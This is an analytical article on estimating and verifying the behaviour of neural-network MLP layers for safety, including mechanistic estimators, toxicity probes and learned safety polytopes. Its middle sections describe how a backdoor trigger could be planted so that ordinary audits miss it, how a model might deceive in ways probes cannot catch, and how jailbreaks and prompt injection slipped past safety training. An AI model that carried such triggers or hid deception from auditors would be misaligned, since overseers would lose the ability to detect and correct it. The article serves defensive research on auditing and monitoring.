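In the trained version, the difference between the two output scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the positive numbers a₀ and a₁ vary between six regions. The sign is right everywhere in four of the regions. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes in a sliver beside the line x₀ = x₁. The width of the sliver gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Finding this rate took a handful of calculations, while an equally precise estimate from random inputs would take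 tens of thousands of samples.

Listing regions can work very well when there are only six. For the next network, which has 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers, the researchers used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. In a network with 432 parameters, which handles ten numbers, they worked out what a few of the 16 neurons do. One holds approximately the largest number that came before the most recent one. Most of the other neurons are too densely connected to interpret like this, and the researchers couldn't turn what they knew into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. They would consider matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough, but even OPT-125M has nearly 300,000 times as many parameters.

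### Estimating an average without running the network

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) take a typical-case approach in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights over inputs that are independent standard normal numbers. They calculate the estimate from the weights without running the network, whereas the obvious method is to run it on many random inputs and take the mean. The Alignment Research Center, where they work, calls such an estimate mechanistic.

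For a single layer, the calculation can be exact. If a neuron's sum is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average output after ReLU is

μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ)

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. In the three-neuron example f, the sums for x and y have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so those neurons average 0.399 each. The third sum, x + y − 1, has mean −1 and standard deviation √2, which gives 0.200. The average of f is therefore 0.399 + 0.399 − 0.200 = 0.598. To get a standard error of 0.01 by sampling, we would need roughly 2,700 random inputs.

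In later layers, the sums are no longer exactly normal, because the ReLUs have distorted them. Wu and colleagues track the distortion with cumulants, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The method, cumulant propagation, has four steps:

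1. Choose a maximum order K and write down the cumulants of the input.
2. At each weight matrix, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones.
3. At each layer of ReLUs, approximate the new cumulants with a series and drop the terms that matter least.
4. At the output, read off the means.

In a wide random network, two different neurons are only weakly correlated, so the dropped terms become very small as the width grows. Terms that involve the same neuron more than once don't shrink this way, so the algorithm has to treat them separately. When Wu and colleagues removed this separate treatment, the error stopped falling as the width grew.

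For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of about ε. The best version of cumulant propagation takes time proportional to n/ε², so it is faster by a factor proportional to n. Its mean squared error falls as 1/n^K. The proofs assume polynomial activation functions and a small enough ε, but experiments with ReLU matched the predicted scaling, and GELU gave similar results. Cumulant propagation doesn't depend on sharp borders between regions, so it avoids the difficulty that smooth activations cause for exact methods.

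### Results for rare events and deep networks

Measured in arithmetic operations, the best versions beat sampling at width 256 by a factor of around 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 in networks with four. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the code.

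The advantage is larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation so that the network's average output became the probability that a sum exceeds 3. An event much rarer than 1 in 5,695 will probably not appear in a sample of 5,695 inputs, so sampling is useless for estimating its probability. With similar computation, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for events 100 times rarer, or about 1 in 570,000. This matters for safety because a dangerous behaviour might be too rare to appear in testing.

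Depth is the main weakness. With eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version was already worse than sampling. In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center opened a contest for better algorithms, acknowledging in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its own methods break down as depth grows. The first main round used 32-layer networks. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries tended to be variations of sampling, so the organisers made the next round's networks wider and only 16 layers deep. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant's summary of published entries, reports that the third-order method's advantage fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32.

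### Trained and hostile networks

All these results are averages over random weights. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would drop them. The Alignment Research Center hopes to give the algorithm "advice" about which ones to keep and to update it at each step of training. Wu and colleagues describe the aim as separating the weights into a structured part selected by training and a random part that the existing method could apply to.

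This plan rests on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an average-case version, which says that for any architecture and any level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling on average over random networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture a broader version that covers trained networks, provided the estimator also has information about how training selected the weights. They call this bold because it would imply that we could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) reported progress on trained two-layer MLPs, but Wu and colleagues still list trained MLPs in general and MLPs with adversarially chosen weights as open problems.

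Even a perfect estimate of an average would not be a worst-case guarantee. Suppose a supplier adds a neuron to a single-layer network with 256 inputs. The neuron has an output weight of a million and switches on only when the input extends more than 10 units along one hidden direction. A random normal input switches it on with probability about 10^−23, so it changes the average output by less than 10^−18. Yet an input of length 11 in that direction makes the neuron add a million to the output, and a typical random input is longer than that, at about 16.

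## Checking safety-relevant behaviour

Someone has to write a property down before anyone can prove it, whether by branch and bound or by explaining the network. For the collision-avoidance networks, engineers could write properties in terms of distances and angles. Developers of language models worry about toxic text, hidden triggers and deception, and an auditor of an MLP layer would have to express each of these as inequalities on the layer's inputs and outputs.

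### Toxic output

For toxicity, the auditor wants to show that no prompt in a stated set produces a toxic reply. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The first obstacle is that this definition depends partly on how readers are likely to react, which nobody can calculate from activations alone.

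Researchers usually use a program's score as a stand-in for the behaviour they want to check. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) counts a reply as toxic if a separate classifier scores it at 0.5 or higher. "The score is below 0.5" is a precise inequality, but proving it would not show that a reply is non-toxic when the classifier is wrong.

To state a property of one layer, the auditor also needs a direction in the residual stream. A linear probe provides one. It is a weighted sum p·x, with weights chosen so that the value is high for toxic text and low for other text. The layer adds its output to the residual stream, so it changes the probe's value by p·MLP(x). The auditor can then try to prove that

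p·MLP(x) ≤ c for every x in a set S

Verifiers can accept a property in this form. For example, if f were the layer's contribution along p, our earlier proof would show that the layer never raises the toxicity reading by more than 1 on the unit square.

But this limits toxicity only if the probe measures it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced most of a toxicity probe's score to two features in the model's first layer, one of which responds to strong expletives and slurs. A politely worded attack on an ethnic group might score low on such a probe, while a complaint that quotes an insult might score high.

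### A hidden trigger

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. An auditor who knows the trigger can test it. Otherwise, the auditor has to show that no added string causes a harmful change in behaviour. This requires distinguishing harmful changes from legitimate ones, since adding "answer in French", for example, should change the whole reply.

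For a single layer, the auditor could try to calculate an upper bound on how far any input can push the residual stream in a chosen direction. This would expose the crude backdoor from the previous section, the neuron with an output weight of a million, because even a simple bound calculated from the weights would be enormous.

A more careful attacker would use a push of ordinary size. To turn a refusal into compliance, a trigger may only need to change which of two possible next tokens is more likely, and many harmless inputs produce pushes just as large. No limit c would then separate the backdoor from normal operation.

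*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, in some kinds of model, an attacker can plant triggers that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights. So no efficient audit is guaranteed to find every trigger in every model, and a model may contain a trigger even if a search finds none.

### Deception

Deception is the hardest of the three to define. Roughly, the auditor wants to show that the model never tries to mislead someone by asserting something that its internal state represents as false. This requires one inequality for "represents as false", another for "asserts", and some way to recognise an attempt to mislead.

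A probe trained on true and false statements is a candidate for the first inequality, but its training labels record what people know to be true, which may differ from what the model represents as true. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* also found that the most informative features behind a truthfulness probe detect falsehood rather than truth. If those features respond to the wording of typical false statements, the probe could miss a carefully worded lie.

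A mismatch between internal state and output isn't enough to show deception either. Ma and Wolfinger's lens often recovered the right city when the model named a wrong one, but their prompts contained a misleading premise, so confusion is a simpler explanation than deception. A model can also mislead people by saying only true things and omitting an important fact, in which case a truth probe would have no false statement to detect.

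Barez and colleagues warn that deceptive behaviour may go undetected and that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Ladner and Althoff point out that this could happen if a transcoder matches a layer closely but has no feature for some unsafe concept. An auditor who reads only the transcoder's features would then miss that concept.

### Toxicity features from the MLP partition

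Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2024) made the most direct attempt to use MLP regions for safety, in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*. They describe a text with seven numbers per layer and train a small classifier on them. For each token, they calculate the share of neurons that are on and the distance to the nearest border. The seven numbers are the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the shares over all tokens, and the minimum, mean and standard deviation of the distances. This gives 224 features for Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, and 560 for Llama2-70B.

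Suppose a text has two tokens, whose vectors at the layer that computes f are (−1, 3) and (2, −0.5). Two of the three neurons are on for each token, so both shares are ⅔. The tokens are about 0.71 and 0.35 from their nearest borders. But they are in different regions, where f equals 1 − x and 1 − y respectively. The features don't identify which neurons are on, so an auditor can't recover the local map from them.

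The exact geometry of ReLU networks also applies only partly here, because these models have SwiGLU layers. The program counts each neuron as on or off by the sign of its gate. The gates divide the input space along flat borders, but the layer's output is nonlinear within each piece.

In the main test, the harmless texts came from a set of general-knowledge questions and from the Pile, a collection that includes code, legal documents and patents. The toxic texts were Wikipedia comments from the Jigsaw dataset and Pile documents to which the researchers had added a toxic sentence. The results below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a random toxic text gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.

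| Detector | AUC | Seconds per text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six public toxicity classifiers | 65.2% to 82.1% | 0.005 to 0.017 |
| Llama2-7B, all layers | 99.2% | 0.061 |
| Llama2-7B, first three layers | 94.7% | 0.005 |
| Mistral-7B, all layers | 98.5% | 0.066 |
| Mistral-7B, first three layers | 93.7% | 0.006 |

These results come from a version of the test without any harmless Wikipedia comments, so a detector could score well on the Jigsaw texts just by recognising Wikipedia comments. The features allow this, since a linear classifier in a separate experiment used them to tell seven sources of text apart, with an AUC of at least 99.3% for each source on Llama2-7B. When Balestriero and colleagues added the harmless comments, the AUC for toxicity fell to 89.8% on Llama2-7B and 88.1% on Mistral-7B. These lower figures are better estimates of how well the features detect toxicity. The Pile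 texts also need a control, such as the same documents with harmless sentences inserted, because inserting any unrelated sentence might change the features.

The features scored 99.88% on the official test set of the Jigsaw competition, where the best entry scored 98.85%. Such a high score is surprising because the researchers found toxic comments that human raters had labelled as clean in the training data, and similar errors in the test data should keep any detector further from 100%.

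Verification would require a proof that the detector flags every toxic text in a stated set, which even a perfect score on test data would not provide. Such a proof again raises the problem of defining "toxic".

### How the prompt limits the regions a token can reach

Balestriero and colleagues also connect regions to the prompt. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the available tokens, so its output lies in the convex hull of those vectors. The sum of the heads' outputs therefore lies in the Minkowski sum of these hulls, whose dimension is at most the number of head–token pairs with nonzero attention.

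Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so in practice the intrinsic dimension is the number of tokens whose weight is more than a tenth of the largest weight in that head. It tends to be higher for prompts whose tokens attend strongly to one another, and when it is higher, a token's vector can reach more of the MLP's regions.

OPT-125M has 12 attention heads per layer, so if we fix the vectors of eight tokens and let only the attention weights vary, the attention output has at most 96 dimensions. Even a 100-dimensional slice can meet at most about 2^631 of the MLP layer's regions, compared with 2^2487 for the whole input space. That is far fewer, but still too many to list. Each prompt also has its own slice, so a limit for one prompt doesn't limit how many regions all prompts together can reach.

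The researchers also report that prompts with a higher intrinsic dimension sometimes got past a model's safety training, but the added text that raised the dimension also changed the subject matter.

### Comparisons with linear probes

Balestriero and colleagues compared their features with complete text classifiers, most of them much smaller than Llama2-7B, but not with a linear probe on Llama2-7B's own activations. That comparison would show whether the partition adds anything. No later study seems to have made it or replicated the toxicity results. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured how linear probes perform on related tasks.

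Linear probes do very well on data like their training data. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) used them to detect when an AI agent has read text containing planted instructions. The linear probes averaged an AUC of 96.4% over four layers, and probes with extra nonlinear layers did worse. A detector built on regions would have to beat a method that computes only one weighted sum.

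Probes do worse on data from new sources. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), the average accuracy of harmfulness probes on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 90% on ordinary test data to 65% on data from a different distribution.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) studied this drop using 105,000 malicious and benign prompts from 18 datasets. In ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset appears in both the training and test data, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 99.6%. When Fomin tested on each dataset after training only on the others, the AUC was 91.2%. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

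A probe can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from, which accounts for much of the problem. Some of the 18 datasets are entirely malicious and others entirely benign, so identifying the source can be enough to classify a prompt correctly. A classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time from sparse autoencoder features. Several standard remedies, including reweighting the samples, didn't close the gap. The spline features also identify sources very accurately, so they need the same leave-one-out test.

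Some geometric information seems to help on unfamiliar data. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) tracks how a vector changes from one layer to the next. It trains detectors on one toxicity dataset and tests them on ToxiGen, whose examples are subtler and have fewer obvious keywords. On Llama-3.1-8B, its method scored 84.2%, compared with 79.6% for a linear probe. The method doesn't use the MLP partition, so the result only indirectly supports a geometric approach.

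### Learning a safe region from examples

Instead of deriving regions from the weights, Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learn one flat-sided region that should contain safe text. They argue that safety constraints are too complex and dependent on context to specify easily by hand, so they learn them from examples labelled safe or unsafe. Their method, SaP (Safety Polytope), takes a vector h from one layer of the model, passes it through a small ReLU layer g, and treats it as safe if

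φ_k·g(h) ≤ ξ_k for every k from 1 to K

Each inequality defines one face of the safe region. Training pushes safe examples to the inner side of every face and each unsafe example to the outer side of at least one.

The safe region is a convex polytope in the space of g's outputs, but it can have separate parts in the model's activation space. For example, suppose h is a single number, g outputs ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), and the constraint requires their sum to be at least 1. Then h is safe only if it is at least 1 or at most −1.

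When a vector is outside the region, SaP looks for a nearby vector inside it before the model produces the next token. It tries to minimise the sum of the absolute changes to the entries. If we leave out g and use the single constraint 3h₁ + h₂ ≤ 6, the vector (2, 2) gives 8 and violates it. The smallest repair lowers h₁ by ⅔, because changing h₁ has three times the effect of changing h₂ by the same amount.

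The table shows how often nine attack methods succeeded in getting harmful output, on average.

| Model | Without SaP | With SaP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% |

Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, barely changed. The training data included examples from the three most effective attacks on each model, so these averages include both attacks seen in training and unseen ones. SaP also made Ministral-8B produce incoherent text under many attacks, which may count as a successful defence even though the reply isn't useful.

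The flat-sided shape seems to help. An ordinary MLP classifier with the same number of parameters labelled text more accurately (92.9% against 90.8% on Ministral-8B), but steering with it gave a weaker defence. Some faces also specialised without category labels. For example, one responded mainly to bullying and another to sexual content.

SaP checks the inequalities exactly but only approximates the repair, using a few optimisation steps, so the repaired vector may still be outside the region. A developer could check the vector again after the repair and stop the reply if it failed. This would guarantee that every token's vector satisfies the constraints at that layer, although a vector inside the region can still lead to harmful text. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SaP lacks a rigorous theory, and that existing results on learning polytopes depend on assumptions that are hard to verify.

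In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) made the region much simpler. They trained a separate set of constraints for each of 14 categories of harm and replaced SaP's original ReLU layer with a sparse autoencoder. For the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B, two planes worked best in 12 categories, and accuracy ranged from about 95% to 99%. For the base version, accuracy was as low as 81% in one category.

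Two inequalities per category are easy to inspect and fast to check. However, Uehara and colleagues tested only on data from the same source as the training data and did not test adversarial attacks. Judging by Fomin's results, accuracy would probably fall on new sources. The lowest score in the instruction-tuned model was for misinformation, where the right label depends on facts about the world as well as the text.

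### Massive activations and adversarial attacks

One of the toxicity features is the distance to the nearest border, which Fahradyan and colleagues link to resistance against attacks. They argue that massive activations push vectors away from borders, and that this produces the movement Humayun and colleagues observed late in training.

Suppose a neuron computes 0.5·x₁ + x₂, and a token has x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 3. The sum is 53, and x₂ would have to fall below −50 to switch the neuron off, so the massive entry x₁ keeps it on for any ordinary value of x₂. More generally, if one entry is large enough compared with the rest of the vector, and every neuron gives that entry enough weight, no neuron can switch within a chosen distance of that vector.

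To test the effect, they attacked models with small changes to the inputs (token vectors, in the language models) and measured how often the prediction stayed the same. They then repeated the test with the largest entries set to zero.

| Model | Unchanged model | Largest entries zeroed | Random entries zeroed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small vision transformer | 39.8% | 21.9% | 38.8% |
| Small GPT trained on Shakespeare | 59.4% | 2.0% | 57.3% |
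| Pythia 160M | 6.6% | 1.0% | 6.1% |

Zeroing these entries also reduced accuracy without any attack, from 63% to 26% in the small GPT and from 41% to 21% in Pythia 160M. Some of the lost resistance may therefore come from general damage to the models. Replacing each large entry with its average value would be a useful comparison, since earlier research found that doing so barely affects performance.

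In the Pythia models, every token has massive activations, so any protection they give extends beyond line breaks and full stops. But the attack still changed about 93% of the unmodified Pythia 160M's predictions, so the protection is weak. The mathematical argument also leaves out attention and normalization. Normalization fixes the length of the vector, so a growing massive entry can't keep moving the MLP's input further from the borders.

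Fewer switching neurons would make small input sets easier for an auditor to verify. But this kind of stability doesn't show that the behaviour is safe, because a model that gives the same toxic reply after every small change to its input is also stable.

### From one layer to the whole model

The model can misbehave even if an auditor has a good definition, a good probe and a finished proof for one MLP layer, because the rest of the computation determines the layer's input and what happens to its output.

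*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) traces the recognition of harmful requests largely to attention, and the writing of refusals to late MLP layers. This suggests checking that whenever a harmfulness probe p·x is above some threshold, the MLP pushes the residual stream towards refusal by at least a set amount. The condition and the result are both inequalities, and a verifier might be able to prove this property for one layer. But if an attacker disguises a request so that the attention layers don't recognise it as harmful, p·x stays below the threshold and the proof doesn't apply.

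Later layers can also undo a limit on the layer's output. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) trained toxicity probes at several layers of Llama-3.1-8B and found that most pairs of probe directions from different layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5. At a similarity of 0.5, a vector of length 10 could score zero on an early layer's probe and as much as 8.7 on a later one, so an inequality for one layer can't simply be reused for another.

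An auditor could follow a set of inputs through every layer, but the set can grow quickly. Fahradyan and colleagues use a bound in which a layer that adds its output to the residual stream can stretch a small difference between inputs by a factor of up to 1 + α. Here, α is the largest stretch that any layer's weight matrix causes. Even if α is 1, a difference could grow by a factor of 2,048 over 11 layers. The real growth may be far smaller, but a proof has to allow for the worst case.

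Attention makes this harder. Ladner and Althoff note that existing methods can enclose attention's outputs, but the resulting sets are often too loose to be useful. They therefore draw each layer's box around sampled paraphrases, and an unsampled paraphrase could fall outside it. When their block-by-block check fails, they suggest enlarging the next block's box or retraining blocks that are hard to verify. Enlarging one box can force the auditor to enlarge later ones.

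Finally, the model runs again for every token it generates, and each new token becomes part of the next input. A proof for a set of prompts covers only the first generated token unless the set also includes the possible continuations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token replies. A statistical guarantee also weakens with length. If the chance of a failure is 1 in 100,000 for each token, it can reach about 1% over 1,000 tokens. Some harms, such as instructions that are dangerous only as a whole, don't appear in any single token.

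### Uses that don't require a complete proof

The geometry can still help an auditor investigate a particular text. If a toxicity probe's score rises sharply at one ReLU layer, the auditor can divide the rise exactly among the neurons, and the region's inequalities define the inputs for which the same neurons account for it. In a SwiGLU layer, the auditor can also divide the rise exactly, but the result applies only to the chosen input.

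A failed proof can also be useful. If a verifier finds a vector that violates a property, the auditor can search for a real text that produces a similar vector and run the whole model on it. If the model misbehaves, that text disproves any claim that the behaviour never occurs, and anyone can reproduce the result without trusting the verifier.

Geometric signals are also fast enough to compute for routine monitoring. The spline detector that uses three layers takes about five milliseconds per text, and Uehara and colleagues report that their check takes less than a millisecond at each generation step. But a monitor for rare behaviour produces many false alarms. Suppose one text in 1,000 is toxic, and a monitor detects 95% of toxic texts but also flags 1% of the others. Out of a million texts, it would flag 950 toxic ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 12 would be real. A developer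 could use the monitor to choose which texts to examine, but blocking every flagged text would mostly block harmless ones.
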